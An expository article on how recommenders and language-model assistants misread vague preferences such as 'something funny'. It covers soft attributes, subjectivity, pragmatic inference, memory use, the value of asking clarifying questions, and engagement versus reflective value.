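# How recommenders and AI assistants misread vague user preferences

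## What a vague request leaves open

Recommender systems choose items for a person, such as films, songs, restaurants or products, from a catalogue too large to browse. People also ask for recommendations from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, programs that learn to write text from vast amounts of existing text. Both kinds of system get vague requests, like "something funny", "a quiet restaurant" or "a good gift". A request is vague when several different outputs would satisfy its wording but the person would welcome only some of them. The person's intent is whatever they would accept as a good answer, whether or not they said it. A system that answers a vague request has to work out the unstated part of the intent, and it can get it wrong.

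In *Subjective Attributes in Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2022), Radlinski, Boutilier and colleagues, then at Google, used the example request "I'd like to watch something funny". They argued that nearly all conversational recommenders treat a word as if it meant the same thing to everybody. Netflix invited almost the same request when it announced a search feature based on generative AI in *Unveiling Our Innovative New TV Experience*, giving "I want something funny and upbeat" as a sample phrase. Lazzaro (2026) reported in *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* that by September 2026 the company was piloting an interface in which viewers talk through what they are in the mood for.

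### What a recommender does with the sentence

The crudest method is to look up "funny" as the comedy genre and return comedies. But genre is a hard attribute, a property that can be checked in a catalogue, like price or director, while funniness is a soft attribute. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) formally defines a soft attribute as a property that is not a fact everyone could verify and agree on, but for which it still makes sense to say that one item has more of it than another.

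The lookup ignores how funny each film is and whether viewers disagree about it. It treats all comedies as equally funny and leaves out a crime film even if it is funnier than any of them. Tags, which are labels that users type in themselves, only partly solve this. A film either has a tag or doesn't, so a tag can't rank two films that both have it. Tag collections also have gaps. Balog and colleagues took soft attributes from real conversations about films and found only 47% of them in a widely used tag collection.

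A more capable recommender starts from behaviour. Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from many people's ratings, without any description of the items. If viewers who share your ratings on forty films also loved a forty-first, the method predicts that you will too. Modern versions learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user and every film, so that similar users have similar numbers, as do similar films. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds up the results.

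These systems learn from explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a preference the user states on purpose, such as a star rating, a "not interested" click, or a sentence describing what they like. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as clicks and watch time. It is plentiful but hard to interpret, since a film may play to the end because the viewer loved it or because they fell asleep.

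None of these numbers is labeled "funny". In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) showed one way to connect the word to them. They used MovieLens, a public dataset with 20 million ratings and 465,000 tags from 138,000 people on 27,000 films. They learned embeddings from the ratings alone, then compared films that users had tagged with a given word to films that the same users had tagged only with other words. They searched for the direction through the embeddings that best ranks the first group above the second. A film's funniness score is how far it lies along the "funny" direction.

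Suppose a political satire has the embedding (1.5, 1), a slapstick film has (0.5, 2), and our viewer has (2, 1). Her predicted ratings are 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 for the satire and 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3 for the slapstick. If "funny" points along (0, 1), the satire scores 1 for funniness and the slapstick 2, so the system scores the film she would probably enjoy more as less funny. When she asks for something funny, the system can shift her embedding along the "funny" direction, say to (2, 3). The totals, now used only for ranking, become 6 for the satire and 7 for the slapstick, so the slapstick moves to the top of her screen.

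This method has two limits. First, a straight direction implies that a viewer wants either as much of the attribute as possible or as little as possible, which is a poor fit for someone who likes films somewhat violent. Göpfert and colleagues get round this by looking for directions inside the neural network that produces the embeddings, where the relation between attribute and liking can be nonlinear. Second, ratings can reveal only attributes that affect them. As a check, the team added an artificial tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year, and their methods predicted it barely better than chance. The method can learn "funny" from ratings easily enough, but someone still has to decide whose sense of the word it has learned.

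### What an assistant does with it

A language-model assistant given the same sentence can reply with a film title straight away. Its training gives it a default, some mixture of what people have written about funny films. The current conversation may narrow that default, for instance if the viewer mentioned earlier that her parents are visiting. Stored preferences, which are facts saved from earlier conversations and added to later ones, may narrow it further.

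ChatGPT's memory has two parts, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. It keeps details that a user has asked it to remember, and it takes information from past chats. If you once said you like Thai food, it may take that into account when you ask what to have for lunch. Since April 2025, the second part has covered all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A background process called "dreaming" picks out useful facts without the user asking. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the version OpenAI introduced in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reported that, by OpenAI's own measure, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to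 71.3% in 2026.

An assistant could also ask what she means before answering, but assistants often skip such clarifying questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) looked at research agents, assistants that search for material and write up an answer. When a query lacked key information, the agents most often answered without acknowledging the gap. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

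The viewer also contributes to this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. A woman with two small children beside her on the sofa could easily leave them out of her request because, to her, they are the most obvious fact about the evening.

### How people differ over one word

Radlinski and colleagues distinguish three forms of subjectivity.

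Degree subjectivity means that people order items the same way but disagree about where a word starts to apply. Two shoppers agree on which of two cameras costs less, but one calls a camera "inexpensive" and the other, on a tighter budget, doesn't. Price is a hard attribute, so a word can be subjective even when the catalogue lists the attribute it describes. In the invented example, two viewers might both place the slapstick (2) above the satire (1). If one calls a film funny from 0.5 upwards and the other only from 1.5, the satire fits a request for a funny film only when the first viewer makes it.

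Sense subjectivity (also called semantic subjectivity) occurs when people use the same word for different qualities and so order items differently. The main example is "funny", which one person uses for clever dialogue, dark humour or political satire, and another for physical comedy. Their senses of the word differ in this way if they would rank some pairs of films in opposite orders. Suppose a second viewer's "funny" points along (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). The satire then scores 1.5 for him and the other film 0.5. A system that averages the two viewers into a single direction, (0.5, 0.5), gives both films 1.25 and cannot rank them, although each viewer has a clear favourite. Real senses of "funny" surely overlap more than that, and Radlinski and colleagues expect large groups of people to share roughly the same one. Göpfert and colleagues could predict who would apply the tag "funny" less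 accurately than who would apply "sci-fi", which is consistent with people using "funny" in different senses.

Compositional subjectivity arises when people use the same word for different combinations of simpler properties. A young parent who asks for a "safe" car may mean one with child restraints, traction control and a good crash-test rating, while a sports-car enthusiast may mean one with high-performance brakes, racing seats and a heads-up display.

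Each of these calls for a different repair. A system can fix a misplaced threshold by asking about one or two films near it. It can find out what a user means by a "safe" car by asking whether crash-test ratings matter, without showing any cars. For a difference of sense, Radlinski and colleagues think the system will generally need the user's judgment of particular items, such as whether one film is funnier than another. A critique, in which the user compares what they want with an item on the screen ("like this but less violent"), gives the system the same kind of evidence without a question.

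The border between sense and composition looks less firm than the framework suggests. If a catalogue already has reliable labels for slapstick and satire, a system can ask which of them the viewer wants, and "funny" then works more like "safe". Whether a word needs examples or can be handled with a definition depends partly on which simpler words the system already has. The authors would probably accept this, since they call the framework a preliminary sketch and say that data are needed to determine how common each form is and whether the division holds up.

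Context affects all three. A viewer may want different films with friends than with children, which is a change in preference. Radlinski and colleagues add that the meaning of a word can change too. The same person may use "funny" differently in the two settings, and may call a milder film "violent" on a family night. A restaurant that counts as "posh" in someone's home town may not when they are abroad, and music that is "chill" at two in the morning may not be at six in the evening. A camera can look expensive or cheap depending on the other items on the screen. What a listener calls "sophisticated" may also change slowly over years of listening to a genre.

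### Subjectivity, ambiguity and noise

Radlinski and colleagues distinguish subjectivity from two other reasons why people's labels disagree, noise and context. Noise comes from users clicking the wrong button or tagging carelessly. More data corrects for noise because random errors cancel out, but it doesn't resolve subjectivity. If half the population uses a label to mean satire and half uses it to mean slapstick, a million extra ratings will only give a more precise estimate of a compromise that suits neither half. They therefore call an attribute subjective only if a significant number of people disagree about it reliably, after allowing for noise, and robustly, after allowing for context.

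Two people who have read every page of a novel can still disagree about whether its plot is "predictable", even though they have the same facts. Their disagreement does not fit a definition of ambiguity as a lack of information, in which the hearer does not know enough to determine what the word means.

Projects that pay crowds of people to label data usually treat disagreement as a sign of bad work. When the aim is to find out how people differ over what is "funny", filtering out disagreement can remove those differences from the data.

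The distinction is less clear when the system is serving a single user. It doesn't know which sense she has in mind, and for the system that is missing information like any other. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which has several interpretations, from an underspecified one, which is clear but leaves out something needed to answer it. "Something funny" is both, because it leaves open what "funny" means and doesn't say who is watching. It is also subjective, so the answer that settles the meaning for this viewer may be wrong for the next person who types the same request.

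There is some direct evidence that people interpret vaguer wording in more ways. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) defines the softness of a description as the extent to which it permits several valid interpretations. In the study, 62 people wrote one-sentence interpretations of descriptions of school essays, which ranged from the concrete ("an introduction, a body, and a conclusion") to the loose (well-argued ideas). Separately, people who had not interpreted a given description rated how soft it was. Across 50 descriptions, the softer ones drew more distinct interpretations, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The counts are approximate because the two researchers who grouped the answers often disagreed about which ones belonged together, though their totals were usually close. The study also covered only descriptions of essays, so the result may not carry over to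 requests for comedies.

Holter and colleagues also point out that users may not have a settled meaning for a system to uncover. People may work out what they mean only after seeing how a system has applied their words, and they may change their minds in the process. In one set of dialogues, average softness on a five-point scale fell from 3.02 to 2.00 as the speaker became more specific, then rose to 3.53 when the speaker contradicted an earlier statement. Defining intent by what the user would accept avoids part of the problem, since a viewer who can't define "funny" can still turn a film down, though she might accept the same film tomorrow.

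### How an answer can be unsuitable

An answer can match the request as worded and still be one the viewer does not want. For "something funny" the main ways are these:

- Wrong sense. She meant dry political satire and gets people falling off ladders.
- Wrong degree. The film is her kind of humour, but it is a gentle drama with four jokes in it. For other words the miss can go the other way, as when "a bit spicy" produces a dish she can't eat.
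- Wrong occasion. The film would have been perfect with friends on Friday, and tonight she is watching with a six-year-old.
- Offensive or unsafe. The jokes mock a group she belongs to, or the film is harmful for someone in the room. With "a good gift", the equivalent is a box of nut chocolates for a person with an allergy.
- Narrowed to old tastes. She once praised a dark satire, and every request for something funny since then has brought back more of the same.

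The last of these often comes from over-personalisation, the use of stored preferences that are irrelevant to the request. Old preferences can also be hard to delete. OpenAI says ChatGPT may hold remembered information in several places, including a memory summary, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps, and warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

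Fixing one error can cause another. If a system remembers that a viewer means satire when she asks for something funny, it interprets the word correctly but is more likely to narrow what it recommends. If it avoids films that might offend her, it may recommend ones too mild for her to find funny. Some designs let the viewer make part of the choice. Netflix's AI Discover, which Moss (2026) described in *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch*, has viewers pick a theme such as "Family Movie Night", which specifies the occasion. It also has a "Something Different" option for when the suggestions don't seem right. In its search beta, Netflix invites people to refine the results by adding words to their query, which works if they can describe what they want.

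### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal theory derives what a system should infer, or when it should ask, from an assumption about how people choose their words and clicks, so its conclusions are only as good as that assumption. Rating studies, in which many people judge the same items, can show whether people agree on which films are funnier. Comparisons between language models and people can show whose sense of humour a model's default choices resemble. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test requests. The testers know what each request leaves out, so they can count how often an assistant detects the omission, though the "user" is often another program. Experiments that ask only some people a clarifying question can show whether asking improves the answers. Audits, field experiments and incident reports from services in use cover real customers at full scale, but outsiders can rarely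 check what those customers wanted.

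## Theory: inferring intent from words and deciding when to ask

People leave things out of a request because they expect the listener to supply them. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher of language Grice (1975) explained how listeners do this. Grice treated conversation as a form of cooperation in which each person expects the other's remarks to suit the purpose of the exchange. A remark should be relevant and give as much information as the purpose requires. It should also give no more than that, though Grice was less sure of this part. Similarly, someone helping to mend a car should hand over four screws when the job needs four, not two or six.

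Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker left unsaid. Suppose a driver standing beside her stopped car says she is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She concludes that, as far as he knows, the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise his remark would not help her.

According to Grice, a listener works out what a speaker implies from the ordinary meaning of the words, the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, the context and some background knowledge. Both people must have access to all of this, and each must know or assume that the other does. Recommenders and assistants often don't meet that last condition. If a viewer has two small children beside her on the sofa, anyone in the room would understand her request, but the system can't see the children. Stored preferences can cause the opposite problem,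 since an assistant may hold facts about her that she has forgotten it has.

### Reasoning about why she chose those words

Grice's account gives no numbers. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, supplied some with a model now known as Rational Speech Acts. The listener in the model considers each thing the speaker might mean and asks how likely she would have been to choose these words for it:

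P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener calculates the right-hand side for each candidate meaning, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(meaning) is how likely each candidate was before the speaker spoke. For P(words | meaning), Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers favour specific words, so a speaker is half as likely to choose a word that fits two objects as a word that fits only one.

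A later review of the model, Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), illustrates it with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and she says the first. "Glasses" fits two faces, while "hat" would have identified one. A speaker whose friend wears the hat therefore says "glasses" with probability ½ ÷ (½ + 1) = 1/3, while a speaker whose friend has only glasses must say "glasses". If the faces were equally likely to begin with, the listener should believe with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 that the friend is the one with only glasses. Similarly, if a viewer is looking at two comedies, one of them animated, and asks for "the funny one", she probably means the one that isn't animated, since she could have said "the cartoon".

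Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person saw a set of simple objects that varied in two ways, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group, the listeners, bet on which object a speaker meant by a word like "blue". A third group bet on the object without knowing the word, which gave a measure of P(meaning). The third group's bets alone hardly predicted the listeners' bets (a correlation of 0.19), but the full model's predictions correlated with them at 0.99. Some of that fit came from cases where the model gave an object a probability of 0 or 1. Without those cases, the correlation was still 0.87. The task was much simpler than finding a film in a catalogue, though, because speakers had only a couple of words to choose from and everyone could see all the objects.

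The model needs an extension for words like "funny", because the listener doesn't know exactly what the speaker means by them. Goodman and Frank describe a version in which the listener infers the word's meaning together with the facts. For "tall", the listener must infer the height at which the word starts to apply. If that height were eight feet, "Bob is tall" would be very informative but almost certainly false, so the listener settles on a lower threshold, and on a different one for trees than for people. A recommender could treat degree subjectivity the same way and estimate how funny a film must be before this viewer would call it funny. In principle, it could also handle sense subjectivity by giving each sense of "funny" a probability and revising it with each request.

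All versions of the model need a list of what else the speaker could have said, which is short in a laboratory game but endless for a real request. Real speakers also choose their words under time pressure, take too little account of the listener, and add redundant details. For example, people playing the game with the faces often say "glasses and no hat". Goodman and Frank answer that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers, perhaps optimistically, and that how rational speakers are is a separate question. That defence works for a theory of human listeners but helps a recommender less, because a recommender has to find what the viewer wants to watch even when she phrased her request badly.

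### Three ways to use stored preferences

An assistant with a memory can use stored preferences as well as the user's words to interpret a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. Because the stored preference and the request are both about music, the assistant retrieves the preference and recommends fast tracks.

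Feng and colleagues define three levels of assistant by how they treat stored preferences. Level 0 ignores them and looks for the intent that best matches the wording, weighted by how common that intent is:

P(intent | request) ∝ match(request, intent) × P(intent)

Level 1 adds to the conversation whatever stored preferences resemble the request, and takes them literally:

P(intent | preferences, request) ∝ match(request, preferences, intent) × P(intent | preferences)

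Level 2 reasons as Frank and Goodman's listener does. It asks how likely this user would have been to word the request this way if she had each intent:

P(intent | preferences, request) ∝ P(request | intent, preferences) × P(intent | preferences)

Take a viewer whose stored preferences put dark comedy at 0.8 and family comedy at 0.2. Tonight she asks for "something funny for the family". Someone who wanted dark comedy would hardly ever say that, so let the probability be 0.02. Someone who wanted family comedy might well say it, so let that be 0.5. (All the numbers are invented.) Level 2 then calculates:

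- dark comedy: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016
- family comedy: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The total is 0.116, so the probability of family comedy is 0.1 ÷ 0.116, or about 0.86. Her history favoured dark comedy by four to one, but her wording favours family comedy by 25 to one and outweighs it. Because she likes dark comedies and they are funny, a Level 1 assistant might recommend one about a contract killer, which would be unsuitable for the children. Level 0 would probably do fine tonight because her request includes the word "family", but on other evenings it would offer her the same comedies as everyone else.

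The result depends heavily on the 0.02. If people who want dark comedy used the phrase with probability 0.1 instead, perhaps because their families are all adults, the probability of family comedy would be only 0.56.

The assistant can also use the formula to interpret what she leaves out. Suppose she asks only for "something funny". If she would be equally likely to say that whichever kind of comedy she wanted, the assistant learns nothing new and the probability of dark comedy stays at 0.8. But if she knows that the assistant remembers her taste, she has a reason to mention the family whenever she wants something different. Suppose, then, that she would say only "something funny" with probability 0.7 when she wants dark comedy and 0.2 when she wants family comedy. The probability of dark comedy then rises to 0.56 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.93. The assistant is right to treat the omission as confirmation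 only if she knows what it has stored, which is again Grice's condition about shared knowledge. If she has forgotten that she once praised a dark satire, the omission isn't evidence that she wants dark comedy, and an assistant that treats it as evidence will narrow its suggestions without good reason.

No one has a table of these probabilities, and Feng and colleagues argue that a language model's general knowledge can't supply them directly. Their Level 2 system works around this by prompting the model, for each candidate intent, to imagine the ideal request and judge how close the actual one comes. It ranks the intents by closeness, ranks them again by how plausible they are given the stored preferences, and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks. The idea is that if she could have asked for dark comedy in a much better way and didn't, she probably doesn't want it.

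However, ranks lose information. In the example above, family comedy ranks first on wording and second on history, and dark comedy is the reverse. With only these two candidates, the rank sums are equal, so the system would choose between them at random, even though the full formula decides the case at 0.86. Still, the workaround made fewer errors than simpler prompts in Feng and colleagues' tests, where ordinary assistants were poor at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

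### What a question is worth

When the probabilities remain close, the system can ask. The standard way to decide whether it should is to calculate the value of the information. Let utility be a number for how good an outcome is for the user. The value of a question is then:

V = expected best utility after the answer − best expected utility now

For the first term, the system finds the best action it could take after each possible answer and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the value of the best action it could take without asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* starts from this formula and illustrates it with a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. The system could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The request leaves both details open, but if the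 picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood is probably worth more.

Suppose a viewer requests "something funny", and the system assigns probability 0.7 to slapstick and 0.3 to satire. A match has utility 1 and a miss has utility 0. Without asking, the system's best choice is slapstick, which has an expected utility of 0.7. If it asks which she means and she answers correctly, it always gets a match, so the expected utility is 1. The value of asking is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

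Now suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.95 to slapstick and 0.05 to satire. Asking would raise expected utility by only 0.05. If the time and patience needed to answer reduce her utility by 0.1, the system should just play the slapstick. But if a miss has a utility of −2 instead of 0, perhaps because the film is for her grandmother's birthday, the best choice without asking has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. Asking would then raise expected utility by 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 lost by answering, so the system should ask.

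In cases this simple, the value of the question is the chance of a miss multiplied by the difference in utility between a match and a miss. If asking lowers utility by 0.1, the system should ask when it is less than 90% sure in the low-stakes case and less than about 97% sure in the high-stakes case. A fixed rule such as "ask when confidence falls below 90%" would work in the low-stakes case but ask too rarely in the high-stakes one.

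A rival approach scores questions by how much their answers would reduce uncertainty, regardless of how much a wrong guess would matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this to uncertainty about the user's goal, in tasks where the system uses software tools on the user's behalf. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Asking "slapstick or satire?" removes 0.88 bits when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.29 bits when they are 0.95 and 0.05. The measure is useful when a system can't put a number on the stakes, and the two approaches will often agree in a task that fails unless every detail is right. For films, though, an answer can tell the system a lot about a viewer without affecting tonight's choice. Learning that she likes silent comedy doesn't help if the service has no silent films. *Proactive Service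 Agents* (2026) states the general result that information cannot have positive value if it would change neither what the system believes, nor what it may do, nor how good its options are.

### From a calendar assistant to sequences of questions

The idea is much older than language-model assistants. In 1999, Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which gives twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. One is to consider how uncertain the system is about the user's goals. Another is to ask the user about important uncertainties, while weighing the risk of bothering them needlessly.

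Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing. Each option had one utility if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't, and the program chose the option with the highest expected utility. As a result, it did nothing when the probability was below a lower threshold, acted when it was above an upper threshold, and asked when it was in between.

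When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz's principle was that an unsure system should do less but do it correctly. Recommenders routinely do something similar, as when a film service shows a slapstick film and a satire side by side. If looking over two posters lowers the viewer's utility by 0.05 and answering a question lowers it by 0.1, showing both is better than asking. That may be one reason a recommender on a television screen can ask fewer questions than a voice assistant, which has to read its suggestions aloud one by one.

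Horvitz's program asked about a single goal, while Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied value of information to a person's whole set of preferences. Their example was prenatal testing, where the best choice depends on how a woman weighs the risk of miscarriage against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Their method started from the spread of preferences among similar people, asked the question with the highest value of information, and updated its estimate of the person's preferences after each answer. It stopped once the expected loss from acting on that estimate was small enough. A recommender can start the same way with a new user, using what other viewers mean by "funny".

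Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that valuing questions one at a time is flawed because sometimes no single answer would change the decision, though two together would. Suppose a viewer may want slapstick or satire, and may be watching with or without children, with all four combinations equally likely. A film suited to only one combination has a utility of 1 if that combination is correct and 0 otherwise. The service also has a bland comedy with a utility of 0.6 for any viewer. With no questions, it should play the bland comedy. After one answer, two combinations remain, so a specific film has an expected utility of only 0.5 and the bland comedy is still the better choice. The formula therefore gives each question a value of zero. But after both answers, the service can pick a film with a utility of 1. Even if each question reduces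 utility by 0.1, asking both yields 0.8, compared with 0.6 for asking neither.

A system that looks only one question ahead would never find this out, and would play the bland comedy every night. Boutilier instead planned the whole sequence of questions, treating the user's preferences as a hidden state that each answer partly reveals. (The POMDP in the title stands for partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for planning with hidden information.) The calculations are heavy because preferences can vary continuously, so Boutilier had to approximate them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* takes a newer approach, training a language model on whole simulated conversations and rewarding it for the missing details it recovers. This also improved results in a trial with people.

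### When the assumptions fail

The examples so far assume that the user knows the answer, that the system's probabilities are right, and that someone knows how much a question burdens the user.

Users don't always know the answer. Chajewska and colleagues note that people find it hard to say how strong their preferences are, that they need training to do so, and that many give inconsistent answers even then. Boutilier's model allows for this by giving each answer a chance of being wrong. Suppose the earlier viewer, who has a 0.7 probability of wanting slapstick and 0.3 of wanting satire, answers correctly 80% of the time. A system that follows her answer gets a match 80% of the time, so the question is worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, down from 0.3, which is barely enough to justify asking. If she is right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the system could do as well by playing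 slapstick without asking. According to Chajewska and colleagues, errors are most common when people are nearly indifferent. This makes the problem a little less serious, because a viewer who is nearly indifferent between the two films won't mind much which one she gets.

The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that things a system rates 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. If it gives slapstick 0.95 when the right figure is 0.7, it will value the question at 0.05 and skip it. The question was worth 0.3, so even after subtracting 0.1 for the effort of answering, the viewer loses 0.2 on average.

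In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can supply the probabilities needed to decide whether to ask a question. Their method prompts a model for the probability of each possible intent, then for how those probabilities would change after each possible answer to a candidate question. It asks the best question only if the expected benefit exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. They tested it with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives separately for each task.

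The method did not always beat the alternatives. In a game that combined guessing animals (1 point) with diagnosing diseases (10 points), Gemini scored 5.01 at an asking cost of 0.05, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.10 it fell behind, with 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a system that never asked anything scored 0. The method asks only when it expects a net gain, so with correct probabilities it would on average do at least as well as never asking. The model most likely overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that calibration was reasonable for animals and worse for diseases, but they could check only the models' top guesses because they had no true distribution of intents to compare with.

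The penalty for asking a question may be the hardest of the three to estimate. Dong and colleagues assigned every question the same penalty and called measuring mental effort an open research problem. Boutilier also used fixed penalties but noted that they could reasonably vary with the user. Horvitz thought the harm from an unwanted interruption depends on how absorbed the person is in something else, and LookOut let users enter their own utilities or simply set the two thresholds. Few viewers would want to enter such settings before a film. But a service that guesses the penalty is deciding for them whether a question is worth asking. The question worth 0.3 should be asked if the penalty is 0.1, but not if it is 0.4.

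### Tastes that form while choosing

A deeper objection is that the user may have no existing preference for a question to uncover. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of research and concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Much of the evidence consists of preference reversals, in which two methods that should rank the options the same way produce systematically different rankings. With films, a viewer might pick the satire when she has to choose but give the slapstick a higher score when she rates them separately. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if different methods produce different rankings.

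This matters because the formula treats utility as fixed and the answer as evidence about it. If asking "slapstick or satire?" produces a preference that asking "clever or silly?" would not have, the formula overestimates how much the system learns from the answer.

Simonson's *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* accepts only part of this objection. It agrees that construction often plays an important role, but argues that much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, and so rely on whatever comparisons are available. Someone who can't say how firm a pillow should be may still have a stable liking for one kind, which becomes apparent when they sleep on it. Simonson calls such likings inherent preferences. According to a commentary, *The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science*, Simonson's paper also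 argues that researchers had often used methods likely to produce construction effects at the expense of realism.

*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that it is unclear what makes a preference "inherent". It also argues that stable preferences can be constructed, since a person may construct the same preference each time. It notes that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing, as well as what they predict they will enjoy. So Simonson's test of sleeping on the pillow doesn't settle whether a preference is inherent, because the way someone chose the pillow may affect how they sleep.

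The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since both accept that some preferences are stable and that the way of asking has some influence. It would help a recommender to know how much the wording affects whether a viewer accepts a film, and a service could measure this by wording the question differently for similar viewers. If Simonson is right about comparisons, viewers should find "is this film funnier than that one?" easier to answer than "how dark do you like your humour?", although the choice of films to compare will itself influence the answer. If the reply is right about enjoyment, a viewer who has just said "satire" may like the satire more for having said it. The question would then have increased her enjoyment without giving the system any information about her earlier tastes, a benefit that the value-of-information formula leaves out.

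## Theory: inferring wants from clicks and pooled ratings

Services often don't ask viewers what they want because they can learn from implicit feedback, such as which films a viewer plays, skips or abandons, without interrupting her. To do this, a recommender has to rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment at Netflix, builds this into its model by assuming that viewers play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to playing nothing, so that more viewing means better recommendations.

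Designers have good reasons to rely on behaviour. It is plentiful and takes no effort from the viewer, while few people fill in surveys. Because it is a record of choices, it is also well suited to predicting further choices. Someone who says she likes documentaries but has played a sitcom every evening this month will probably play a sitcom tonight. Her behaviour can also reveal tastes that she couldn't put into words. People don't seem to dislike the results, either. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that, in experiments, people whose feeds were ranked by predicted engagement were more likely to keep using the service in the long run than people with unranked feeds.

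But a recommender can accurately predict what she will play without predicting what she will be glad she played. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent quick, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

### When a longer session is worth less

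In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) formalize this worry. To separate it from the profit motive, they assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

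Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. For an app that plays funny clips one after another, the model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of a clip to the reflective self while she still wants clips.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
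- q is the probability, after each clip, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that a clip hooks the impulsive self, so that she watches the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self is still enjoying the clips. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a clip fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and loses the time. Adding the phases together gives:

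value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 1.6 and W = 1. With q = 0.8, she wants five clips on average and gains 0.6 from each. The table shows how length and value diverge when the platform changes its clips.

| Clips | p | q | Average clips watched | Value to her |
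|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from five clips to eight. One raises its value to her from 3 to 4.8, and the other lowers it to zero. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the clips more moreish, engagement climbs steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the app is worth nothing to her.

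Moreishness isn't always bad, because a clip that hooks people may also be funnier. If v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that p rises, a session is worth 3 at p = 0 and 4 at p = 0.5. Its value then falls to zero at about p = 0.87, where the average session is longest, at over 11 clips.

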